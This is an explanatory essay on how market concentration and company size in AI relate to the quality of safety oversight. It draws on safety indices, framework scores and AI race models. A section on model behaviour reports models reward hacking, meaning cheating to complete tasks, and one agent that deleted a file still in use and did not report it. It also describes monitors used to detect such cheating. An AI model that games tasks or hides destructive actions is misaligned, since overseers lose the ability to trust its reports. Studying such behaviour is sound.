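# How industry concentration and firm size affect the quality of oversight of AI development

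## What oversight means and how the industry is structured

Oversight of AI development is any arrangement in which someone other than the people building an AI system checks the work and can have it changed or stopped. A few very large companies train the most capable systems, while smaller companies form quickly alongside them. This structure shapes oversight because it affects how many companies a regulator has to watch, how many clients an outside testing firm can attract, how much a company can afford to spend on safety staff, and how closely its rivals follow.

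Internal oversight comes from within the company developing the AI, through its safety teams, internal audit, board and employees who report problems. External oversight comes from people outside the company, such as evaluators, regulators, courts, journalists and industry bodies. For example, oversight is internal if a company's safety team tries to get a new model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, succeeds, and persuades the chief executive to delay the launch until engineers have fixed the problem. It is external if a government institute runs the same test on a copy of the model and an official with legal authority orders the delay.

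The quality of either check depends on five things. Coverage is how much of the company's activity the check reaches; a test of released models misses the ones that only staff use. Access is what the checker may see, and a tester who can only type questions into the finished product learns less than one who can read the training records. Competence is whether the checker understands what it is looking at. Independence is whether the checker can report bad news without risking pay, promotion or the next contract. Power to change a decision means that somebody has to act on the finding.

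A high score on one criterion does not make up for a very low score on another. An evaluator with full access and excellent staff but no power to delay a release can write a good report after millions of people are already using the model. Insiders usually start with better access and more competence, while outsiders start with more independence. Much of the debate about company size is over whether it widens or narrows those gaps.

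### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few companies hold most of a market, or most of an input such as computing power. The simplest measure is the combined share of the four largest firms. Competition authorities mostly prefer the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's market share in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market of four firms with 25% each has an HHI of 4 × 25² = 2,500. Ten firms with 10% each give 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a monopoly gives 100² = 10,000. Because the HHI squares each firm's share, it reflects inequality between firms that the top-four share misses. A market with one firm at 85% and three at 5% each has a top-four share of 100%, the same as four equal firms, but its HHI is 7,300.

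The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines it shares with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), calls a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. A market of five equal firms (2,000) is above that threshold, and a market of six (1,667) is below it. The threshold is a convention and has changed over time. The agencies adopted it in 1982, raised it in 2010 and restored it in the 2023 guidelines, which the current FTC chair, Andrew Ferguson, has kept, according to the law firm Vedder. It is legal for a market to be above the threshold, but the figure matters when two firms want to merge. If the merger would add more than 100 points to the HHI in a highly concentrated market, the agencies presume that it harms competition, and the companies have to show otherwise. Where market shares are hard to measure, as they often are in AI, the agencies may count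 the significant competitors instead.

### Chips, clouds, models and applications

The AI industry has four layers, and they look quite different from one another.

Chips are the bottom layer of the industry. Nvidia supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. That share alone adds more than 4,300 points to the HHI. Chip production is even more concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines it needs. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory. Newcomers cannot easily solve the problem by designing their own chips, because Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the world's advanced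 packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025.

The next group, the cloud companies, fills data centres with these chips and rents out the computing power ("compute"). According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 58% of the capacity of very large data centres of all kinds, the trade publication CIO Dive reported. Ownership of AI compute is heavily concentrated by the top-firms measure but less so by the HHI. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth. If the other three split the remaining 36% evenly, the five contribute roughly 1,160 points to the HHI, and the many smaller owners add little. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together own just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies.

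The third layer is models. Few companies are frontier developers, meaning they train models at or near the highest level of capability. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of the compute that the five best-equipped developers were using in December 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. The last two columns below apply the HHI calculation to these estimates, as if the five developers were the whole market.

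| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 |

A score of about 2,200 is slightly above the American threshold, but the estimates behind it are rough. The one for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The score also depends heavily on counting only the five labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts their share at less than half of the world's AI compute, with the rest going to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video models, and many other uses.

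Revenue is more concentrated than compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $105 billion by August 2026, compared with roughly $175 billion for the whole generative AI market in June. Their share is therefore about 60%, though this is a rough estimate because the dates differ and because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms while OpenAI counts only the portion it receives. Every other company whose main business is developing models was below $1 billion a year at last report. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms, some of them parts of larger groups, earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

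Applications, the products that other companies build on these models, are the fragmented layer and the one with the weakest data. The Decoder, citing an analysis by the news site The Information, reported that 34 leading AI start-ups had combined annual revenue of close to $80 billion, 89% of which went to OpenAI and Anthropic. The other 32 therefore shared about $9 billion, and only a few of them had passed $500 million. The sample excludes thousands of smaller firms and the AI products of Microsoft and Google. It also doesn't show how far the model developers have moved into applications themselves. Much of Anthropic's growth, for example, came from its own coding tools.

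Five kinds of company work in these layers. Technology groups, such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, own data centres and older businesses that pay for them, and Google and Meta each have their own frontier lab. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent large labs, with tens of billions in revenue, no parent company and very little hardware of their own. New labs train their own models and have raised a lot of money but earn little so far. Elon Musk's xAI was one in 2023, but it is now part of SpaceX, so it counts as a technology group's lab. Application start-ups, such as the search company Perplexity, build products mainly on models that others trained. Open-weight developers, such as the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek, publish their models' trained parameters, or "weights", so that anyone can download, run and alter the models. These kinds overlap, and Meta has been both a technology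 group and an open-weight developer.

### Why so few companies train frontier models

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives the standard economic account of why the industry is concentrated. A company pays a large sum to train a general-purpose model before it serves any customers. Adapting the model to a particular use costs much less, and answering one more request costs very little. If F is the fixed cost, q the number of customers and c the cost of serving one, the average cost per customer is F/q + c, which falls as q grows. The compute for training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost around $130 million, which is $130 per customer for a million customers and $1.30 for a hundred million. A small developer with an equally good model cannot match a larger developer's price without losing money.

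The same model can draft letters, check code and answer medical questions, so a company that has paid to train it can enter many markets at once. Economists call this an economy of scope, and Korinek and Vipra expect it to be very large for general-purpose models.

The fixed cost keeps rising. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that spending on training compute for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure was $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Part of that pays for serving customers; in 2025, OpenAI split its spending about evenly between serving customers and research. But a newcomer competing at the frontier has to pay for the research before it has any customers.

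Talent and data also concentrate the industry. Researchers prefer employers with enough compute for them to work on the best models, so compute helps a firm recruit as well as improve its models. Large technology companies hold emails, searches and videos that nobody else can train on. Many news sites now block the programs that collect text for AI training, so latecomers can use less of the open web than the first developers could.

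Some companies are also vertically integrated, meaning they own or control successive layers. Cloud companies have invested heavily in the labs that rent from them. Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024, and Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet both hold stakes in Anthropic. Larger companies have absorbed some smaller labs without a formal merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence to its technology, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra call these deals "acquisitions by proxy". Labs that stay independent can still depend on competitors. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent one entire data centre and part of another.

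Fierce competition can itself leave a market with few firms. When Korinek and Vipra wrote in November 2024, the four top-ranked models were so close that users preferred the first to the fourth only 58% of the time, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Such low prices are good for customers but leave nothing to recover the cost of training, so only companies with patient investors or another source of profit can sustain them for long.

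Epoch AI's extrapolation points towards further consolidation among the largest AI companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had a fifth of the world's AI compute, and their compute grew a third faster each year than the total, they would have around 80% within five years. The calculation is deliberately naive, and limits on chip supply or financing could well break the trend first.

### What works against concentration

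The cost of any given level of AI capability is falling very fast. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a September report from Epoch AI, put the decline at about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, recount that in January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

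This helps would-be frontier developers less than it seems to. The estimate covers the cost of running a model, and a lower running cost helps an application start-up more directly than a company that wants to train a rival to GPT or Claude. The estimate also holds the score fixed. A company with modest funds can soon offer last year's capability cheaply, but by then the frontier has advanced and costs more to reach.

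Estimates of how fast prices are falling also differ. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted 21,024 posted prices for model quality and found a fall of 0.73 log points a year, which is roughly a halving. The price buyers paid per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models use long chains of reasoning that make each task more expensive. Much of the gap between the two estimates arises because Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu tracked what sellers charge across the market. Roodman's measure is better for judging whether a latecomer can match an old capability. But when Zhu dropped benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the index moved by 0.49 log points a year, and any price series based on benchmark scores is open to the same problem.

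Open-weight models put more direct pressure on the large labs, since a start-up that can run a free model does not have to accept a large lab's terms. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, and the gap was widening slightly. Epoch AI later found a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. With a lag of that size, only the large labs have their newest capabilities for less than a year, and a dangerous capability is unlikely to stay for long with the few companies that overseers watch most closely. Open-weight releases could stop for lack of funding, since somebody has to pay to train a model that earns nothing directly. Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because its income came from advertising.

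### Whether the market is too concentrated

Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, said of the AI industry at an antitrust event in March 2026 that "concentration does not seem to be a problem here right now" (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026). As evidence, he said that the United States has at least five frontier labs and that they overtake one another on benchmarks nearly every week. He urged antitrust enforcers to be wary of stepping in.

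The market has changed quickly since 2023, which gives him some support. Korinek and Vipra's first draft, in September 2023, described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4, and xAI had gone from its founding to third place in 17 months. In 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue. An HHI measures concentration at a single point in time, so it does not capture these changes. Still, five labs are few by the government's own standard, because a market of five firms has an HHI of at least 2,000 whatever their shares.

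In July 2024 the FTC, the Justice Department, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority and the EU's competition commissioner issued a joint statement on AI, which Korinek and Vipra describe as a rare step. It raised concerns about concentrated control of inputs, large firms extending their market power into AI, and partnerships between companies that might otherwise compete. Those concerns are mostly about chips, cloud computing and investment stakes, while Baasch's argument is about models, so both can be right. Korinek and Vipra also worry that if AI comes to do most cognitive work, the companies that control it would hold unprecedented political and social power.

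The number of frontier developers matters for oversight even where customers are getting a good deal. Five companies are few enough for a regulator to know each one well, but in economists' models of technology races, they are also enough for each to cut corners out of fear of the others. AI companies have asked Washington for antitrust exemptions so that they can agree to limit AI development. FTC chair Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both these exemptions and more safety regulation, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

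## How oversight quality differs between companies

The AI companies that score best on safety practice are all large, but several other large companies score badly. No small developer scores well. The evidence comes mainly from two comparisons, one of companies' safety practices in general and one of their written commitments. Both have flaws that affect what they can show about size.

### The AI Safety Index

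The broader comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

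Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then gave letter grades against a fixed standard. Each reviewer graded only domains within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and averaged the six domain scores, using a scale where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

Governance and Accountability is the domain closest to oversight, but it covers only whistleblowing (three indicators) and a company's legal structure (one indicator). Outside testing comes under Risk Assessment, while decision-making authority and audits come under Safety Frameworks. The last column below converts the letter grades for these three domains back into points and averages them.

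| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance and Accountability | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | C+ | B- | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | C+ | C+ | 2.20 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | C+ | C | 2.00 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ | C- | 1.43 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | F | D- | 0.23 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | D- | 0.47 |
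| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D- | D | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | F | 0.00 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | 0.00 |

The top four keep their order on the narrower average, but the gap below them grows. Z.ai and Alibaba owe much of their overall score to a C- for Current Harms, which includes performance on safety benchmarks. xAI got an F there, partly because people used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. Without that domain, xAI moves ahead of both Chinese companies.

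The three leaders are ahead mainly on coverage and competence. They test their models for dangerous capabilities by documented methods, bring in outside testers and pay people who find flaws. Like the other companies, they are weak on the independence of their oversight and its power to change a decision. The reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment against its executives' wishes. Coverage is also incomplete. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing relates to internal use of a model, and that testing finished after staff had been using the model widely for some time.

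### Scores and company size

Size can mean staff, revenue or computing power. Compute is the easiest to compare here, because Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 cover the five best-equipped developers and all five are in the index. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

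OpenAI ranks first on compute and second on overall score, Google DeepMind ranks second on compute and third on score, and Anthropic ranks third on compute and first on score. Meta and xAI rank fourth and fifth on both. The squared differences in rank add up to 6, so Spearman's rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those would give a correlation of 0.7 or more, so a match at least this close would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

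The other four companies use less compute than these five, but their order is unknown. Depending on the order, the correlation for all nine companies is between 0.67 and 0.90. The five developers with the most compute also have the five highest scores on the narrower oversight average.

This is some evidence that better-resourced developers have better oversight, but it is hard to conclude much more from nine hand-picked companies. The five best-equipped developers are also all American, while the other four are Chinese or French, so any effect of American law, investors or press attention would look like an effect of size. The result also depends on how size is measured. If the whole group counts, Meta and Alibaba are among the largest companies in the index, yet both score well below Anthropic, which has no parent company.

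The spread of scores within each group is more informative than the correlation. The three small developers, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, all scored badly, between 0.33 and 0.88. The six large companies scored between 0.65 and 2.66, which covers almost the whole range of scores in the sample.

Companies' scores also change faster than their sizes. Between the Winter 2025 edition and this one, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a change of leadership, which has little to do with the company's size.

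### What companies promise in writing

A safety framework is a company's published document saying how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these documents for SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard, and firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One of the four groups of criteria, risk governance, covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

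| Company | Overall | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% |

Company size explains less of the variation here. Magic and Cohere, the two smallest companies on the list, are near the bottom, as the AI Safety Index would suggest. But Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which are among the largest companies in the world, are close to the median. They have had boards, auditors and compliance departments for decades, but little of that appears in their AI frameworks. For the five developers with compute estimates, the rank correlation between compute and the risk governance score is only 0.1.

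Anthropic and OpenAI lead both comparisons. Both are independent labs, whereas most of the other large companies are technology groups. That distinction fits the results better than size does, although two companies are very little evidence for it.

Companies score low partly by choice. Stelling and colleagues combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion and found that a company matching all of them would get 54%, three times the median. In risk governance it would get 75%, against a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the governance gap is so wide because banks, airlines and nuclear operators developed governance methods long ago, so AI companies would mostly have to adopt existing ones. Methods for estimating the risk of a frontier model may not exist yet. The 54% is probably a little generous, since taking the highest of twelve scores favors any that the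 researchers set too high.

Smaller companies have some of the best individual commitments. G42, an AI group based in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% for its management risk committee, while no other company scored above 25%. It also scored 90% for promising an annual external audit of its compliance. Naver, a South Korean internet company, tied with OpenAI at 90% for board oversight of risk. Companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had the highest score on 16 of the study's 65 criteria, but they include Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, so 16 can't be read as the number of criteria on which small firms led.

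There are two reasons to discount G42's result. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so a good score on SaferAI's criteria is unsurprising. They also point out that companies away from the frontier may be under less pressure to carry out what they promise. It is easy for a company to make an ambitious commitment about very dangerous models when it is not close to building one.

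The median also leaves out companies that published no framework. Six companies, including Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), had promised frameworks at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul but had not produced them. Counting each as zero would lower the median from 18% to 13.5%.

### How far to trust the scores

Both comparisons depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume that companies' official reports are true. This probably helps large companies, which can pay people to write long model cards and fill in questionnaires. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the four companies that did not answer have the four lowest scores. They may have missed out on points by not describing safety work that outsiders could not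 see, or they may have had little to report, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

Stelling and colleagues tried to limit this problem by scoring only the frameworks and ignoring model cards and research papers, partly because larger companies publish more, which could bias the results towards those companies. This may be why company size matters less in their study, though they also looked at a different set of companies.

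Reading only the frameworks can give a wrong impression of a company's oversight, because neither study can check what happens inside the company. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that review safety decisions. The next version replaced their names with an "appropriate governance function", and the company lost points, though the councils may still meet as before. A framework can also make oversight look better than it is. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

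An older project, Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, measures disclosure directly. The Future of Life Institute cites the index's October 2023 and May 2024 editions as a baseline for how much developers disclose about their models. The index measures disclosure separately from safety, but it does not show whether anyone can act on what a company discloses.

Some of the bias is against large companies. Journalists, courts and former employees produce far more evidence about Meta than about Z.ai, and a small company can have a clean record simply because nobody has investigated it. The reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, and Alibaba for retaliating against an employee who reported a sexual assault. They had no such cases for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers saw nothing to evaluate for those companies, while others gave weight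 to the lack of reported retaliation.

Comparing countries is also difficult. Chinese law requires AI companies to file details of their algorithms and carry out security assessments before launching a service. Penalties include fines, suspension and loss of licence. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of these rules and suggested that they may partly explain why Chinese companies make so few voluntary commitments. A company that answers to a strict regulator may see less reason to publish its own framework. But the institute noted that China had no binding national rules on the severe risks that frontier models pose, so the law does not cover everything missing from these companies' documents.

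The grades also depend on the reviewers' judgement. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the seven reviewers disagreed, and the 0.01-point difference between Z.ai and Alibaba is meaningless. One of the institute's indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Reasonable people disagree about that proposal, and a company's view of it has little to do with whether anyone checks its work. SaferAI's scores are also judgements, but Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780, so readers can at least dispute each one.

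The two studies' overall scores agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.9 across the five companies in both. The correlation for governance is only 0.6, mainly because the studies rank Google DeepMind and xAI in opposite order. The institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C- and xAI an F, while SaferAI put xAI slightly ahead, with 16% to Google DeepMind's 12%. The institute graded mostly whistleblowing and SaferAI mostly decision-making and audit, so either company's governance score depends on which definition of governance is used.

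Both comparisons leave out most of the industry, including the thousands of application start-ups and most new labs. The institute chose companies largely by their models' rank on a public leaderboard, and SaferAI could score only companies that had published a framework. The poor results for small companies therefore come from a handful of developers that train their own models, and applying them to start-ups in general would be guesswork.

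### Model behaviour is a different quantity

Testing the models would be simpler than relying on the documents. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security start-up Gray Swan, includes results for 20 models on "reward hacking", which means cheating to complete a task. The score is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which a model that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

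Cheating rates vary widely even within one company. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, according to Gray Swan. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, Faisal reports, nearly eight times as often as Neon. The same executives and board were in charge for all three models, so cheating rates don't reliably measure the quality of a company's oversight. Google DeepMind would rank fairly well if judged by Neon but worst of the companies tested if judged by Flash.

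Size does not predict these results well either. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, and two Anthropic models cheated in 4.1%. But the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) that Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, and that open models from Nvidia, one of the largest companies in the world, were among the worst, along with those of the much smaller Z.ai and Moonshot.

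Different tests can also rank companies differently. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to check everything the models did in its cybersecurity evaluations for cheating. Three OpenAI models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and two Anthropic models in 7.8% and 9.1%, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the findings. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Anthropic did better than OpenAI in these evaluations but worse in Gray Swan's tests. The tasks were different and the models were older, so both results can be right.

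According to 茄子, AISI's explanation is that cheating depends heavily on the techniques used to train a model. That would explain the differences within Google DeepMind, and it shows why a model's behaviour is a poor measure of a company's oversight. Gemini 3.8 Flash could have been released with a high cheating rate for at least three reasons. Perhaps the company's testing was incomplete, and nobody ran a test like Gray Swan's before release. A safety team may have found the problem but lacked the power to change the decision. Or the people responsible may have known about the problem and judged it acceptable for a model of that kind, in which case the checks worked and the disagreement is about standards. Telling these apart requires records of who knew what and who decided, which outsiders mostly can't get.

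## How the number of rivals affects safety effort

Competition between developers could contribute to any of those three explanations, since each is more likely in a company that is in a hurry. Economists and AI researchers have modeled this competition mathematically, and in most of these models, more rivals lead to less safety. Evidence from real companies is much more limited than the theory.

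### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team draws a capability c at random from the range 0 to µ, with every value equally likely, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

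The larger µ is, the more ability matters compared with corner-cutting. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is enough for the weakest possible team to catch the strongest if µ = 1, but closes only a quarter of the gap if µ = 4.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and everyone gets 0 after a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A market in which the winner takes all the profits has high enmity even if the rival teams like each other.

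Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Every team then chooses the same s and wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the team gains εes/µ. It also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore

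1 − µ/(en) if µ is less than en, and 0 otherwise.

With e = 1 and µ = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 90% for ten. Risk rises with the number of teams because a team with many rivals will probably lose, so it rarely suffers from its own recklessness, while the benefit of skimping on safety is just as large. Each extra team adds less risk than the one before, so going from five teams to four would lower the risk only from 80% to 75%.

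### What the teams know about one another

Information changes the results a great deal. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues at e = 0.5.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

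The middle row contains the only exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), capped at 1, which is complete safety. Weak teams cut safety because they are unlikely to win otherwise, and strong teams have less need to. At e = 0.5, a team with one rival is completely safe if its capability is at least 1.5, but a team with four rivals needs at least 3. Extra rivals therefore lead a team of a given capability to choose less safety, but they also make a strong team more likely to win.

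At µ = 1, no team is strong enough to be completely safe, and the first effect outweighs the second. At µ = 4, the second slightly outweighs the first. The winner takes some risk in 24% of races between five teams and 14% of races between two. But the best of five weak teams is usually not far below the threshold, so the average risk in those races is a sixth with five teams, compared with a third with two. At this level of enmity, the second effect outweighs the first only when µ is above about 3.8. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and that merging them is usually better.

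When capabilities are public, the leader's choice of safety level depends on the gap Δ between it and the team in second place. To win, the follower has to choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it, where s is the leader's safety level. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower gives up if letting the leader win is worth at least as much as winning, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without being challenged. With e = 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.5 can be completely safe, while a leader ahead by 0.1 runs an 80% risk of disaster. The average gap is µ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams, so adding teams shrinks the gap and always increases the risk when capabilities are public.

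In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were closest to the first case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. The public case fits today's labs better, because they can test each other's released models and see the same benchmark results, although they hide their unreleased work. In the public case, the frequent changes of lead that the White House's Ryan Baasch welcomed would mean that Δ is close to zero, and the leader could take almost no safety precautions without falling behind.

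Enmity can matter as much as the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by all firms to donate part of any enormous profits. Because the winner keeps less, losing is less bad, and effective enmity falls. If e = 0.5, firms pledge half of their winnings, and they regard a donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, the paper's formula gives an effective enmity of about 0.31. With five teams, public capabilities and µ = 1, this lowers the risk from 67% to 52%, about as much as removing two of the teams would.

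### Newer models of the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them. This is because a firm that drops out gives up its chance of winning but would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival.

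In their model, giving each firm more resources can improve safety as well as speed when there are few competitors, according to *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the University of Chicago's summary of the work. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the incentive to hurry. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, so a month's delay usually reduces the total danger, and a lab accepts the delay if the reduction is large enough. For N racing labs the required reduction, or "hurdle", is

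Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second grows because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from. If all labs had to follow one rule, the hurdle would be just r, or 0.25% a month.

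| Racing labs | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These probabilities are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and set κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on capability research. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, but it assumes that adding a lab does not in itself add danger if all labs keep the same pace. If each lab brings its own fixed danger, individual labs may slow down as the field grows beyond three, but total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated. Risk also depends on how sensitive the market is to who arrives first. Halving that sensitivity cuts the risk for three labs to 49%, slightly more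 than removing one lab would.

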